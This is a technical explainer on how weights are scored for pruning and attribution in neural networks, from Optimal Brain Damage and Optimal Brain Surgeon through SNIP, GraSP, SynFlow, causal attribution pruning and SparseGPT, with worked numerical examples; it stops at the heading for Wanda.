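# Objective functions for scoring model weights in attribution and pruning

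## What does it mean to score a weight against an objective?

In work on attribution and pruning, an objective function is the quantity a researcher measures while removing parts of a neural network. The more removing a weight changes this quantity, the higher the weight's score. Engineers who want a smaller, faster network use these scores to find weights they can delete. Researchers who study how a network works use them to find the weights that a behaviour depends on, and sometimes delete those weights.

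The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters. A language model is a network of this kind that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words (tokens), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Current models have billions of weights.

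Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of a response. If the model gives the response a probability p, the loss is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the loss is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes the gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Training uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

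Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. Attribution comes before pruning and assigns each part of the network a share of the credit for the network's output.

### The general form

Call the objective J. It can be any quantity that someone can compute from the network on stated data. The score of a weight w is then

score(w) = J(with w set to 0) − J(with w as it is).

Mozer and Smolensky gave an early version of this definition in *Skeletonization* in the late 1980s. They scored whole units (each one of the sums inside a layer) by the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They had considered judging a unit by its outgoing weights, but argued against it because large weights can cancel each other out, or feed units that are already near their limit or have little influence further on. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, who introduced Optimal Brain Damage, applied the definition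 to single parameters and called it "more than reasonable" to measure a parameter's importance by the change in the objective function that deleting it causes.

Exact scores take a lot of computation because each weight must be removed in turn and the network rerun on all the data. With 7 billion weights and 512 examples, this comes to about 3.6 trillion forward passes. Le Cun and colleagues already found direct evaluation "prohibitively" laborious for the networks of their day.

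### The first-order score

The way out is to estimate the change from the gradient. Take the loss L as the objective and treat it as a function of the single weight w, holding the rest fixed. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the change in L for a small step in w. Removing the weight is a step of size −w. Put that in, and the change in loss is

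L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w + ½ w² × ∂²L/∂w²,

which is the form that *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives for a single weight. Keep only the term with the first derivative and the result is the first-order score, −w × ∂L/∂w. (Scores that keep the curvature term as well are second-order scores.) A positive value predicts that the loss will rise when the weight goes, so the response will become less likely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use this sign. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, leave out the minus, so in their tables of scores a negative number marks a weight that supports the response. Anyone comparing the two has to flip one of them.

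We can get the same number by multiplying each weight by a switch c, set to 1, and considering how the loss responds as c decreases. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1 is w × ∂L/∂w. Mozer and Smolensky put such switches on units, and Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, scored connections by the network's sensitivity to them before training. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains that SNIP uses the absolute value of this derivative to estimate the size of the loss change. The switches stay at 1 and are only a notational device for obtaining the gradient.

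One backward pass yields ∂L/∂w for every weight, so scoring the whole network takes only one more multiplication per weight. That explains why first-order expansion is, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), the most common way to measure loss change. It can also be accurate. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports a rank correlation above 93% between Taylor-based scores and the true effect of removing filters from image classifiers. However, a filter is a group of many weights, and the paper used the squared version of the score above.

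One weakness of the first-order score, which takes little compute, is that the gradient on the training data is close to zero at the end of training, because training stops where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that some earlier methods dropped the first-order term for this reason, and that pruners of large language models went back to it because second derivatives took too much compute. The score can still be useful, because the gradient on a particular set of responses can be large even if the gradient on all the training data is small, and the gradients of single examples can be large but cancel in the average.

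The other weakness is that first-order estimates leave out interactions between weights. The predicted effect of deleting 1,000 weights is just the sum of their 1,000 scores. But as Shapira and colleagues explain, two weights that each look dispensable may have a large effect when both are removed, and two with high scores may partly duplicate each other. They therefore use the estimates only to choose weights, and take their evidence from the model's behaviour after zeroing them.

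### Three weights, three rankings

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much a weight's score depends on the objective. Its output is 3 × x₁ + 1 × x₂ + 0.5 × x₃. On general data, the mean squares of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.01, 1 and 9. Removing a weight changes the output by the weight times its input, so the mean squared change in output is the squared weight times the mean squared input. There is also a set of "concept" examples in which x₂ is 1 and the other inputs are 0.

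| Score | Weight of 3 | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared output change, general data | 0.09 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared output change, concept examples | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A different weight scores highest in each row, and all the scores are correct. The weight of 3 is the largest in the model, the weight of 0.5 affects the output most on ordinary inputs, and the weight of 1 is the only one with any effect on the concept examples.

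We can test the first-order estimate on the same model. Suppose the model gives a response the probability 1/(1 + e^(−output)). On a concept example, the output is 1, the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Removing the weight of 1 lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 0.693, an increase of 0.380. The first-order score predicts an increase of 0.269, which is too low by nearly a third, but it still ranks the right weight highest because the other two score zero. Adding the curvature term brings the prediction to 0.367.

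Magnitude, in the top row, is calculated without data. The argument for it, as *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) reports it, is that small weights lead to small activations, which have little influence on the output. That holds if the inputs are of similar size. Ranking weights by magnitude is in effect ranking them by output change under the assumption that every input is equally strong. If all three mean squares were 1, for example, the second row would be 9, 1 and 0.25, the same order as magnitude.

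The assumption fails in real networks. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on four inputs. The first was enough to get every answer right, and two of the others only correlated with the answer. The weights were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, following the correlations, while the estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) pruned attention heads, which carry information from one token to another in a language model. Removing the 40 heads of smallest magnitude, out of 336, cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from about 63% to 1.2%. Removing 40 heads chosen by a loss-based score left the model with about half its original accuracy.

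Magnitude works much better as a score when training and pruning alternate. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) describes how repeated rounds of training and magnitude pruning find extremely sparse networks that can still learn to match the original. The data affect the scores in that procedure because training changes the weights.

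### The choices inside a score

The lower two rows of the table differ only in their data. Published scores differ in more ways, and two authors who both use the word "importance" may make very few of the same choices in defining it.

The quantity J need not be the loss used to train the network. Mozer and Smolensky trained with squared error but scored with absolute error, because the derivative of squared error approaches zero as the output nears its target, so cases the network has learned well add almost nothing to the score. In one of their networks, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. Absolute error gave the rule unit a score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Squared error reversed the order, giving the rule unit 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, because the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best.

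Other choices of J do not measure error. *Model-Dowser* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, scores a weight by the predicted shift in the model's output, whether or not the shift makes the output worse. *Model-Dowser* presents the score as a way to rank weights and does not claim that it predicts the exact shift. GraSP, which *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) describes in detail, works on untrained networks and takes J to be the gradient flow, roughly the speed at which the network can still learn. A high GraSP score means that removing the weight would help, or at least do little harm, so GraSP prunes the weights with the highest scores. Tanaka and colleagues put many such methods under one formula, a weight times the derivative of some scalar function of the output, and built a score of this type that needs no training data.

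The score also depends on the data and, for language models, on which tokens are counted. When the loss is a sum over tokens, one can score some and ignore the rest. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) starts from Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input, and counts only the inputs at response tokens, on the grounds that unsafe behaviour arises only while the model is generating. In Mishra's experiments, the models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning already contained the answer, so the loss on the answer tokens was only between about 0.0001 and 0.004, which left almost nothing from which to measure any head's importance. Scoring the reasoning tokens instead, and pruning the same number of heads, kept 27.6 more points of accuracy in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 more in another. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the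 results were too noisy to show which choice was better.

Whether to keep a score's sign depends on the purpose. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 1 on half the examples and lower it by 1 on the other half, its average signed score is 0 but its average absolute score is 1. Someone who wants to suppress a response needs the sign, because deleting a weight that suppresses the response would make it more likely. To leave a behaviour alone, they should worry about changes in either direction. Orgad and colleagues, and later Shapira and colleagues, therefore use signed scores on examples of the behaviour they want to remove and absolute scores on examples of what they want to keep. The absolute value has to be taken before averaging, because otherwise opposing changes cancel. Molchanov and colleagues squared the change in loss for a related reason. Trained networks contain units whose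 removal lowers the loss, and the squared score agreed better with the true effect of removal than a signed score did.

How to estimate the score is a separate decision from all of these. Mishra had 336 heads to score, few enough to ablate each one by replacing its output with its average over the calibration data and measure the change in loss directly. For billions of individual weights, the first-order score is often the only estimate that is practical to compute.

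The last step is to select a set of weights using the scores, and the selection rule can matter as much as the score. Weights can be ranked across the whole network or within each layer. Tanaka and colleagues note that ranking across the network usually works better, but can remove every weight in a layer and leave the network untrainable. They trace this failure to how gradient-based scores add up. In a simple fully connected network, the weight-times-gradient products have the same total in every layer, so a layer with a thousand times as many weights has an average score a thousand times smaller, and a single threshold for the whole network prunes the largest layer most heavily.

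Orgad and colleagues take the top fraction of weights for the behaviour they target and remove any that are also in the top fraction for general ability. Shapira and colleagues use the same framework with a different rule. In each weight matrix, they first protect the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They then convert the remaining target scores to percentile ranks within the matrix, because raw scores are on different scales in different matrices, and zero the 1,000 weights that rank highest across the model. A weight can therefore be zeroed ahead of another with a larger raw score if the other is in a matrix where large scores are common.

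## Which weights can go with the least rise in loss?

Engineers who want a smaller network that works as well as the original usually use the training loss as the objective. Le Cun and colleagues gave a statistical reason for this choice. With a fixed amount of training data, networks with too many weights do badly on new examples, and networks with too few cannot represent the data accurately. The researchers therefore traded off training error against complexity, which they measured by the number of nonzero parameters. Every deletion reduces this measure equally, so the best weight to delete is the one whose removal raises the training error least.

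### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues scored weights at the end of training, when the gradient, and with it the first-order score, is close to zero. They used second derivatives instead. These form a square table called the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. A diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along weight i alone. An off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. If each weight i changes by δᵢ, and gᵢ is its gradient, the Taylor expansion of the loss is

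ΔL = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms.

Three assumptions reduce this to a single term. Training has reached a minimum, so the gradients are zero. Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the off-diagonal terms disappear. The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting a weight w means a change of −w, which leaves

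score(w) = ½ h w².

Curvature cannot be negative at a minimum, so the score never predicts that deleting a weight will lower the loss, and taking its absolute value would change nothing. If all the curvatures were equal, the score would rank the weights exactly as magnitude does. The two rankings differ when the loss is much more sensitive to some weights than to others.

The full Hessian of a network with 2,600 parameters has about 6.5 million entries, which was too many for Le Cun and colleagues to compute, so they used only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. Computing the diagonal requires a procedure much like backpropagation and takes about as much computation as a gradient. Their method is to train the network, score every weight, permanently set some of the lowest-scoring weights to zero, retrain, and repeat.

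The test network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting weights in order of score raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the prediction became less accurate, because interactions between deleted weights mattered more and the quadratic approximation is worse for the larger weights then being deleted. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before until about 60% of the parameters had been deleted.

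In another experiment, Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer of an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters, after the scores showed that large groups of its weights were expendable. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on new data, but the network classified more of the new digits correctly. They concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task. A weight can have a large effect on the loss but little or no effect on the decisions the engineer cares about.

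### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, rejected the assumption that weights do not interact. In every problem they studied, many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were about as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the other weights to compensate as well as possible for deleting one, and scores the deleted weight by the rise in loss that remains. Optimal Brain Damage instead computes a weight's score with all the others fixed, and leaves any adjustment to retraining.

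The derivation still assumes a minimum and a quadratic loss. A set of changes δ then raises the loss by ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. The task is to find the smallest such rise among all changes that bring weight q to zero, that is, with δ_q = −w_q. The standard technique for minimising under a constraint is to add the constraint times an unknown multiplier λ, and minimise

½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q).

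Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 everywhere else. The constraint then fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this back gives both the adjustment and the score:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

score(w_q) = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

The diagonal entry of the inverse is large when adjusting other weights can largely compensate for removing w_q. The minimisation allows the other weights to stay unchanged, so this score can never be higher than the Optimal Brain Damage score. The two scores are equal if the weights do not interact.

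They give different answers in a small example. Weights A and B are 1 and weight C is 0.6. Each has a curvature of 1, the Hessian entry for A and B is 0.9, and the entries for C with A and with B are 0. A linear model has this Hessian if its loss is half the mean squared error, its inputs all have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, the inputs to A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and the input to C is uncorrelated with both.

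| Weight | Value | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score | Adjustment on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | B rises to 1.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | A rises to 1.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |

Optimal Brain Damage removes C, as would pruning by magnitude. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes A or B. A's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, which lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.095. When A is removed, B increases to 1.9 and compensates for most of the loss because their inputs are nearly the same, whereas no other weight can compensate for removing C.

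The low score for A holds only if B changes. If someone deletes A and leaves B at 1, the loss rises by 0.5, almost three times the rise from deleting C. Ranking weights by the Optimal Brain Surgeon score and then zeroing the lowest, without updating the others, is therefore a mistake. The scores are also valid for only one deletion. Once A is gone and B is 1.9, B's score is about 1.8, the highest in the model. Deleting both A and B raises the loss by 1.9, ten times the sum of their original scores. Hassibi and Stork therefore delete one weight, update the rest and recompute the scores before deleting another. In their method, a low score means that other weights can replace this one, even though the network may be using it.

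The original tests of Optimal Brain Surgeon used small networks. One network with nine weights was trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. The network still had zero error after the Optimal Brain Surgeon deletion and update, but retraining could not restore zero error after either of the other deletions. From some other starting points, magnitude or Optimal Brain Damage picked a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three benchmark logic problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. In a larger network of 5,546 weights, two rounds of pruning with retraining in between left 1,560 weights and a lower test error than at the start.

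The method is hard to use on large networks because it needs the inverse Hessian. Hassibi and Stork found a way to compute this matrix in a single pass through the data, one training example at a time, but it still has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Methods for pruning large language models, such as SparseGPT, therefore apply the formula to one layer at a time.

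Both methods also extrapolate from the loss near a weight's current value, and zero may be a long way from there. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, instead shrink a neuron's weights towards zero in small steps, recompute the gradient at each step, and add up the size of the gradient times the size of the weights. For some neurons in an image classifier, they found that the gradient was small at first and rose sharply as the weights approached zero. A score from the starting point alone would have made these neurons look safe to remove. In one test they removed 85% of the parameters from a classifier with 93.5% accuracy, without retraining it. Magnitude left it with 19% accuracy, a single gradient times magnitude left 90.3%, and the stepwise score left 92.8%. With 90% removed, the single-gradient score left 10%, which is what guessing would give, and the stepwise score 85.4%.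 The cost is a gradient computation for every step. (SInGE uses the gradient of the network's output, and adds up sizes rather than signed values, so the total is not an estimate of the change in loss.)

### Pruning before training

All these scores need a trained network, and training takes most of the compute. Frankle and Carbin used repeated rounds of training and magnitude pruning to find what they called "winning tickets", but this also begins by training the large network. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow are attempts to choose which weights to remove at initialisation, when the weights are still random.

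#### SNIP

Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid repeated cycles of pruning and retraining and their hand-tuned schedules. They objected that magnitude and Hessian scores depend on the scale of the weights, so both need a trained network and are sensitive to design details such as normalisation layers. SNIP computes |w × ∂L/∂w| for every weight on one batch of about 100 examples, keeps the highest-scoring weights up to the chosen budget, and then trains the remaining network as usual.

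The absolute value matters because the network is untrained. In a trained network, a weight whose removal would lower the loss is a good one to remove. Before training, the direction of the effect means little because the weight has not learned anything yet. Lee and colleagues argue that a connection with a large effect in either direction must stay so that training can use it. They also regard Mozer and Smolensky's signed score as unsuitable before training, because it is designed to find the parts whose removal would harm performance least, which presupposes that the network can already do its task.

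A small digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed before training had an error of 1.1%, against 0.9% for the full network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network with 97% of its weights removed had an error of 8.0%, against 8.3% for the full network. The method depends on how the initial random weights are drawn. For one recurrent network, which reads an image row by row, the error was about 47% when the initial weights all had the same variance and 1.8% when their variance was scaled to each layer's size.

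Lee and colleagues also offer pictures as evidence that SNIP finds the connections that matter for the task. When they scored a digit classifier using only images of the digit 0, the surviving first-layer weights formed the shape of a 0. This is partly because the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of the pixel it multiplies, so weights on nearly black pixels get low scores whatever the task is.

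SNIP's formula also works on trained networks. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* uses it to find the part of an image network that computes a particular feature, because the formula had proved effective without fine-tuning after pruning.

#### GraSP

Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, questioned SNIP's objective. Before training, the loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. The pruned network needs to be able to learn, and a connection that has no effect on the current loss may still be how information reaches the rest of the network. When they used SNIP to remove 99% of the weights, it tended to remove almost all of the weights in one layer, creating a bottleneck.

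Their objective is the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights, gᵀg. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by the step size times this quantity, so it measures how fast the network can start to learn. Its derivative with respect to the weights is 2Hg, which means that removing a weight w changes it by about −2w times the entry of Hg for that weight. GraSP drops the factor of 2:

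score(w) = −w × (Hg)_w.

A positive score predicts that learning will speed up without the weight, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores. A second backward pass computes Hg without forming the Hessian. If H were the identity matrix, the score would reduce to −w × g, which is SNIP's score without the absolute value. Wang and colleagues see the Hessian as an advantage because it accounts for dependencies between weights. But the predicted effect of removing many weights is still the sum of their separate scores, so the formula does not show whether two weights could replace each other.

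A network can do well on this objective just because its loss is high, which can make its gradients large. Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by smoothing the network's predictions before computing the score.

GraSP does better than SNIP mainly when very few weights remain, which is consistent with the bottleneck argument. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both had about 74% accuracy after 60% of a network's weights were removed. After 90% were removed, GraSP had 68.1% and SNIP 62.0%. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, SNIP was slightly ahead with 90% of weights removed (72.8% against 72.0%) but far behind with 98% removed (58.5% against 68.9%).

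#### SynFlow

Tanaka and colleagues set out to prevent layer-collapse, the removal of every weight in a layer while other layers still have weights to spare. They showed that it happens because gradient-based scores have the same total in every layer, however large the layer is. To prevent it, they prune a little at a time and recompute the scores after each round. As a layer shrinks, its total is shared among fewer weights, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers, and pruning shifts to those layers. They prove that this avoids layer-collapse if the scores are positive and have the same total in every layer, and if the weights removed in each round have a combined score below one layer's total.

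Recomputing the scores many times on real data would take a lot of computation, so SynFlow uses no data. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an input of all 1s, and takes the sum of the outputs as its objective. In a simple fully connected network, this equals multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adding up the products for all paths. A weight's score is the part of that sum that comes from paths through it.

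Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units. The path through the first unit has weights 0.5 and 4, and the path through the second has weights 1 and 0.1. Keeping the two largest weights leaves the 4 and the 1, which are on different paths, so no signal reaches the output. SynFlow gives the weights 0.5 and 4 a score of 2 each and the weights 1 and 0.1 a score of 0.1 each, so keeping the two highest-scoring weights preserves the whole first path. The scores in each layer add up to 2.1, as the theory requires.

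Tanaka and colleagues ran SynFlow for 100 rounds on 12 combinations of network and dataset. SynFlow did best once fewer than about 3% of the weights remained. When more weights remained, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better, until they collapsed. Running SNIP in several rounds delayed its collapse but did not prevent it. SynFlow's objective uses no information about the task, so its scores cannot show what a weight is for.

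#### Do these scores pick out individual weights?

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* compared all three methods with magnitude and random pruning on four image classifiers. No method for pruning before training was best in every case. Most beat random pruning, and pruning by the magnitude of the random initial weights worked surprisingly well, but none matched magnitude pruning after training. On one network, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, while magnitude pruning after training could remove 93%.

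The same paper then tested whether it matters which weights the methods remove within each layer. It kept the number of weights removed from each layer the same but chose those weights at random. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning at initialisation, so their scores were useful only for deciding what fraction of each layer to remove. Choosing at random does lower accuracy when magnitude pruning is done after training.

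The timing seems to be the cause, since the same formulas do better later in training. When the experimenters applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude to partly trained networks, accuracy rose and shuffling began to reduce it. Even so, the pruned networks matched the full one only when the experimenters waited until nearly halfway through training to prune, and some fell short even then. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) makes a similar point, that pruning before training cannot account for how the importance of weights changes during it.

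Two recent papers qualify this result. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) shows mathematically that magnitude masks approach a uniform pattern in the limit, while SNIP and GraSP masks approach uneven ones. So SNIP and GraSP masks do have structure, even though the shuffling test found no benefit from it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) searches for a good mask instead of scoring each weight by a formula. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, its masks clearly beat shuffled versions of themselves, so the choice of individual weights at or near the start of training can matter.

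### Causal Attribution Pruning

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure the rise in loss directly for each attention head of a language model, as Mishra did, but then apply the result to individual weights. They call the method Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP). They argue that magnitudes and gradients only correlate with importance. A small weight may be essential to a chain of reasoning, and removing a component with a large gradient may do no harm.

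The calibration data are 128 or 256 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each head is scored by how much the loss on the correct responses rises when the head's output is set to zero. A few examples can produce very large rises, so the data are split into three or five parts and the median is used.

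They then rescale the results so that the head with the smallest rise gets a factor of 1 and the head with the largest gets 10. A weight's score is its magnitude times the factor of its head, and they remove the weights with the lowest scores in the whole model. The MLP layers, which process each token separately, have no heads, so their weights get the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

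Only the factor comes from a measurement of loss. Within a head, weights are ranked by magnitude alone, and Sheth and colleagues call the range from 1 to 10 a simple heuristic. The rescaling also depends on the most extreme head. If the largest rise in loss is 1 and the smallest is 0, a head with a rise of 0.01 gets a factor of 1.09. Sheth and colleagues report that in Llama-3 a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, and most heads in the middle layers have effects near zero. For most weights in such a model, the score is therefore close to magnitude alone.

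Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda, the magnitude-times-input score. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with accuracy in percent. Perplexity measures average loss on ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Weights removed | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
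| 10% | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| 20% | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| 50% | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |

The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge with 20% removed, where CAP scored 70.8% and Wanda 43.9%. On the second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods were within 1.5 points at 10% and 20%. Across both models at these two levels, CAP was ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons. At 50%, CAP's scores collapsed on Llama-3, but it was ahead on all three benchmarks for Mistral, including 27.3% against 11.5% on GSM8K.

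Some of these figures are hard to explain as effects of pruning. Wanda's GSM8K accuracy on Llama-3 is higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%. Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge falls from 55.2% to about 34% when either method removes a tenth of the weights, but is 52.6% when CAP removes half. CAP's 6.9% on StrategyQA is far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, so the pruned model must often have failed to produce an answer in the required form. The evaluation uses only the last line of each response, so accuracy partly measures whether the model can still follow a format. The advantage on ARC-Challenge may be real, but it needs replication because accuracy varies so much between settings.

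CAP's higher perplexity at 10% and 20% fits its objective, which measures loss on reasoning problems rather than general text. When Sheth and colleagues calibrated CAP on Wikipedia text instead, in informal comparisons, perplexity was similar but accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge tended to be lower. They blame the collapse at 50% on the MLP layers, whose weights are ranked by a factor measured on attention heads. Masking groups of MLP neurons directly would fix this but take considerable computation.

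## Why do many language-model pruners preserve each layer's output instead?

The loss depends on the whole network, so scoring a weight by its effect on the loss means running the whole model forwards, and usually backwards too. This takes a lot of memory and computation for a model with 175 billion weights, and retraining it afterwards takes far more. Many language-model pruners therefore use a substitute objective, in which they take one layer at a time and try to keep its output the same.

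Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Let X hold the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads the calibration data, with one column for each token. The layer's output is then WX. If pruning turns W into Ŵ, the reconstruction error is

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

which is the squared difference between the old and new outputs, added up over all outputs and tokens. The pruner looks for the Ŵ that has the required number of zeros and the smallest error. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, note that choosing the zeros and the values of the remaining weights together is NP-hard, so an exact solution is unrealistic for large layers and all existing methods approximate.

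### Why the objective is cheap, and what it ignores

Each output depends on only one row of W, so each row can be treated as a separate problem. If a row changes by δ, its error is δXXᵀδᵀ, which is exactly quadratic in δ and zero when δ is zero. Hassibi and Stork had to assume that training had reached a minimum and that the loss was quadratic, but the reconstruction error meets both conditions by construction.

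The rows also share the matrix XXᵀ, because they all read the same inputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this matrix has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the Hessian of a whole model has. The pruner needs no gradients and can work through the layers in order. Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single GPU.

An objective that preserves each layer's output doesn't account for how later layers use that output. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the later layers multiply the first by 1 and the second by 0.01. Deleting one weight changes the first output by 1, and deleting another changes the second output by 2. The squared reconstruction errors are 1 and 4, so the pruner deletes the weight that feeds the first output. This changes the final result by 1, whereas the other deletion would have changed it by only 0.02.

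Reconstruction error also counts every change to a layer's output as damage, even one that improves the model's predictions. It therefore favors keeping a weight that makes predictions worse if that weight has a large effect on the layer's output, unlike a signed loss-based score.

### SparseGPT

Frantar and Alistarh run 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each through the model, taken from C4, a large collection of web text. At each layer they compute H = XXᵀ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. They then apply the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas within each row, adjusting the row's other weights exactly as Hassibi and Stork did. The score of weight m is

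score(w_m) = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm.

(The ½ in the original score cancels because the second derivative of the squared error is 2XXᵀ.)

Applying these formulas exactly would still take too long. Different rows lose different weights, and a deleted weight can no longer compensate for later deletions, so every row would need its own inverse. SparseGPT goes through the columns from left to right, and when it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to the right in the same row. The set of adjustable weights is then the same for every row, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. This cuts the computation by a factor of about the layer's width, but the adjustments compensate less fully for the deleted weights. In the first half of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the reconstruction error was typically about 20% higher than after exact refitting with the same mask.

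SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns. To remove half of a layer's weights, it scores every weight in a block and marks the lowest-scoring half. It then deletes the marked weights column by column, updating the weights to the right as it goes, and scores the next block using the updated values. Choosing one column at a time works worse. Every column would then have to lose the same share of its weights, and the score would rank the weights in a column by magnitude alone, because [H⁻¹]_mm is the same for every row. Choosing nearly the whole layer at once also works worse, probably because the scores then don't reflect the updates.

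The earlier example with weights A, B and C shows how the left-to-right order affects the scores. A and B are both 1, and their inputs have a correlation of 0.9. C is 0.6, and its input is unrelated to the others. If the columns are in the order A, B, C and the error is averaged over tokens, A scores 0.19 because B can increase to compensate. B scores 1 because A is to its left and can no longer change. C scores 0.36. SparseGPT therefore deletes A and raises B to 1.9. With the columns in the opposite order, it would delete B. The scores of A and B differ by a factor of five only because of their positions. Frantar and Alistarh keep the model's existing column order.

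SparseGPT compresses models well. Frantar and Alistarh tested it on OPT, a family of language models, by removing half the weights. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.47 to 13.48, compared with 265 for magnitude pruning. The 175-billion-parameter model's perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, while magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. On two other collections of text, the larger model's perplexity rose a little with SparseGPT.

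### Wanda

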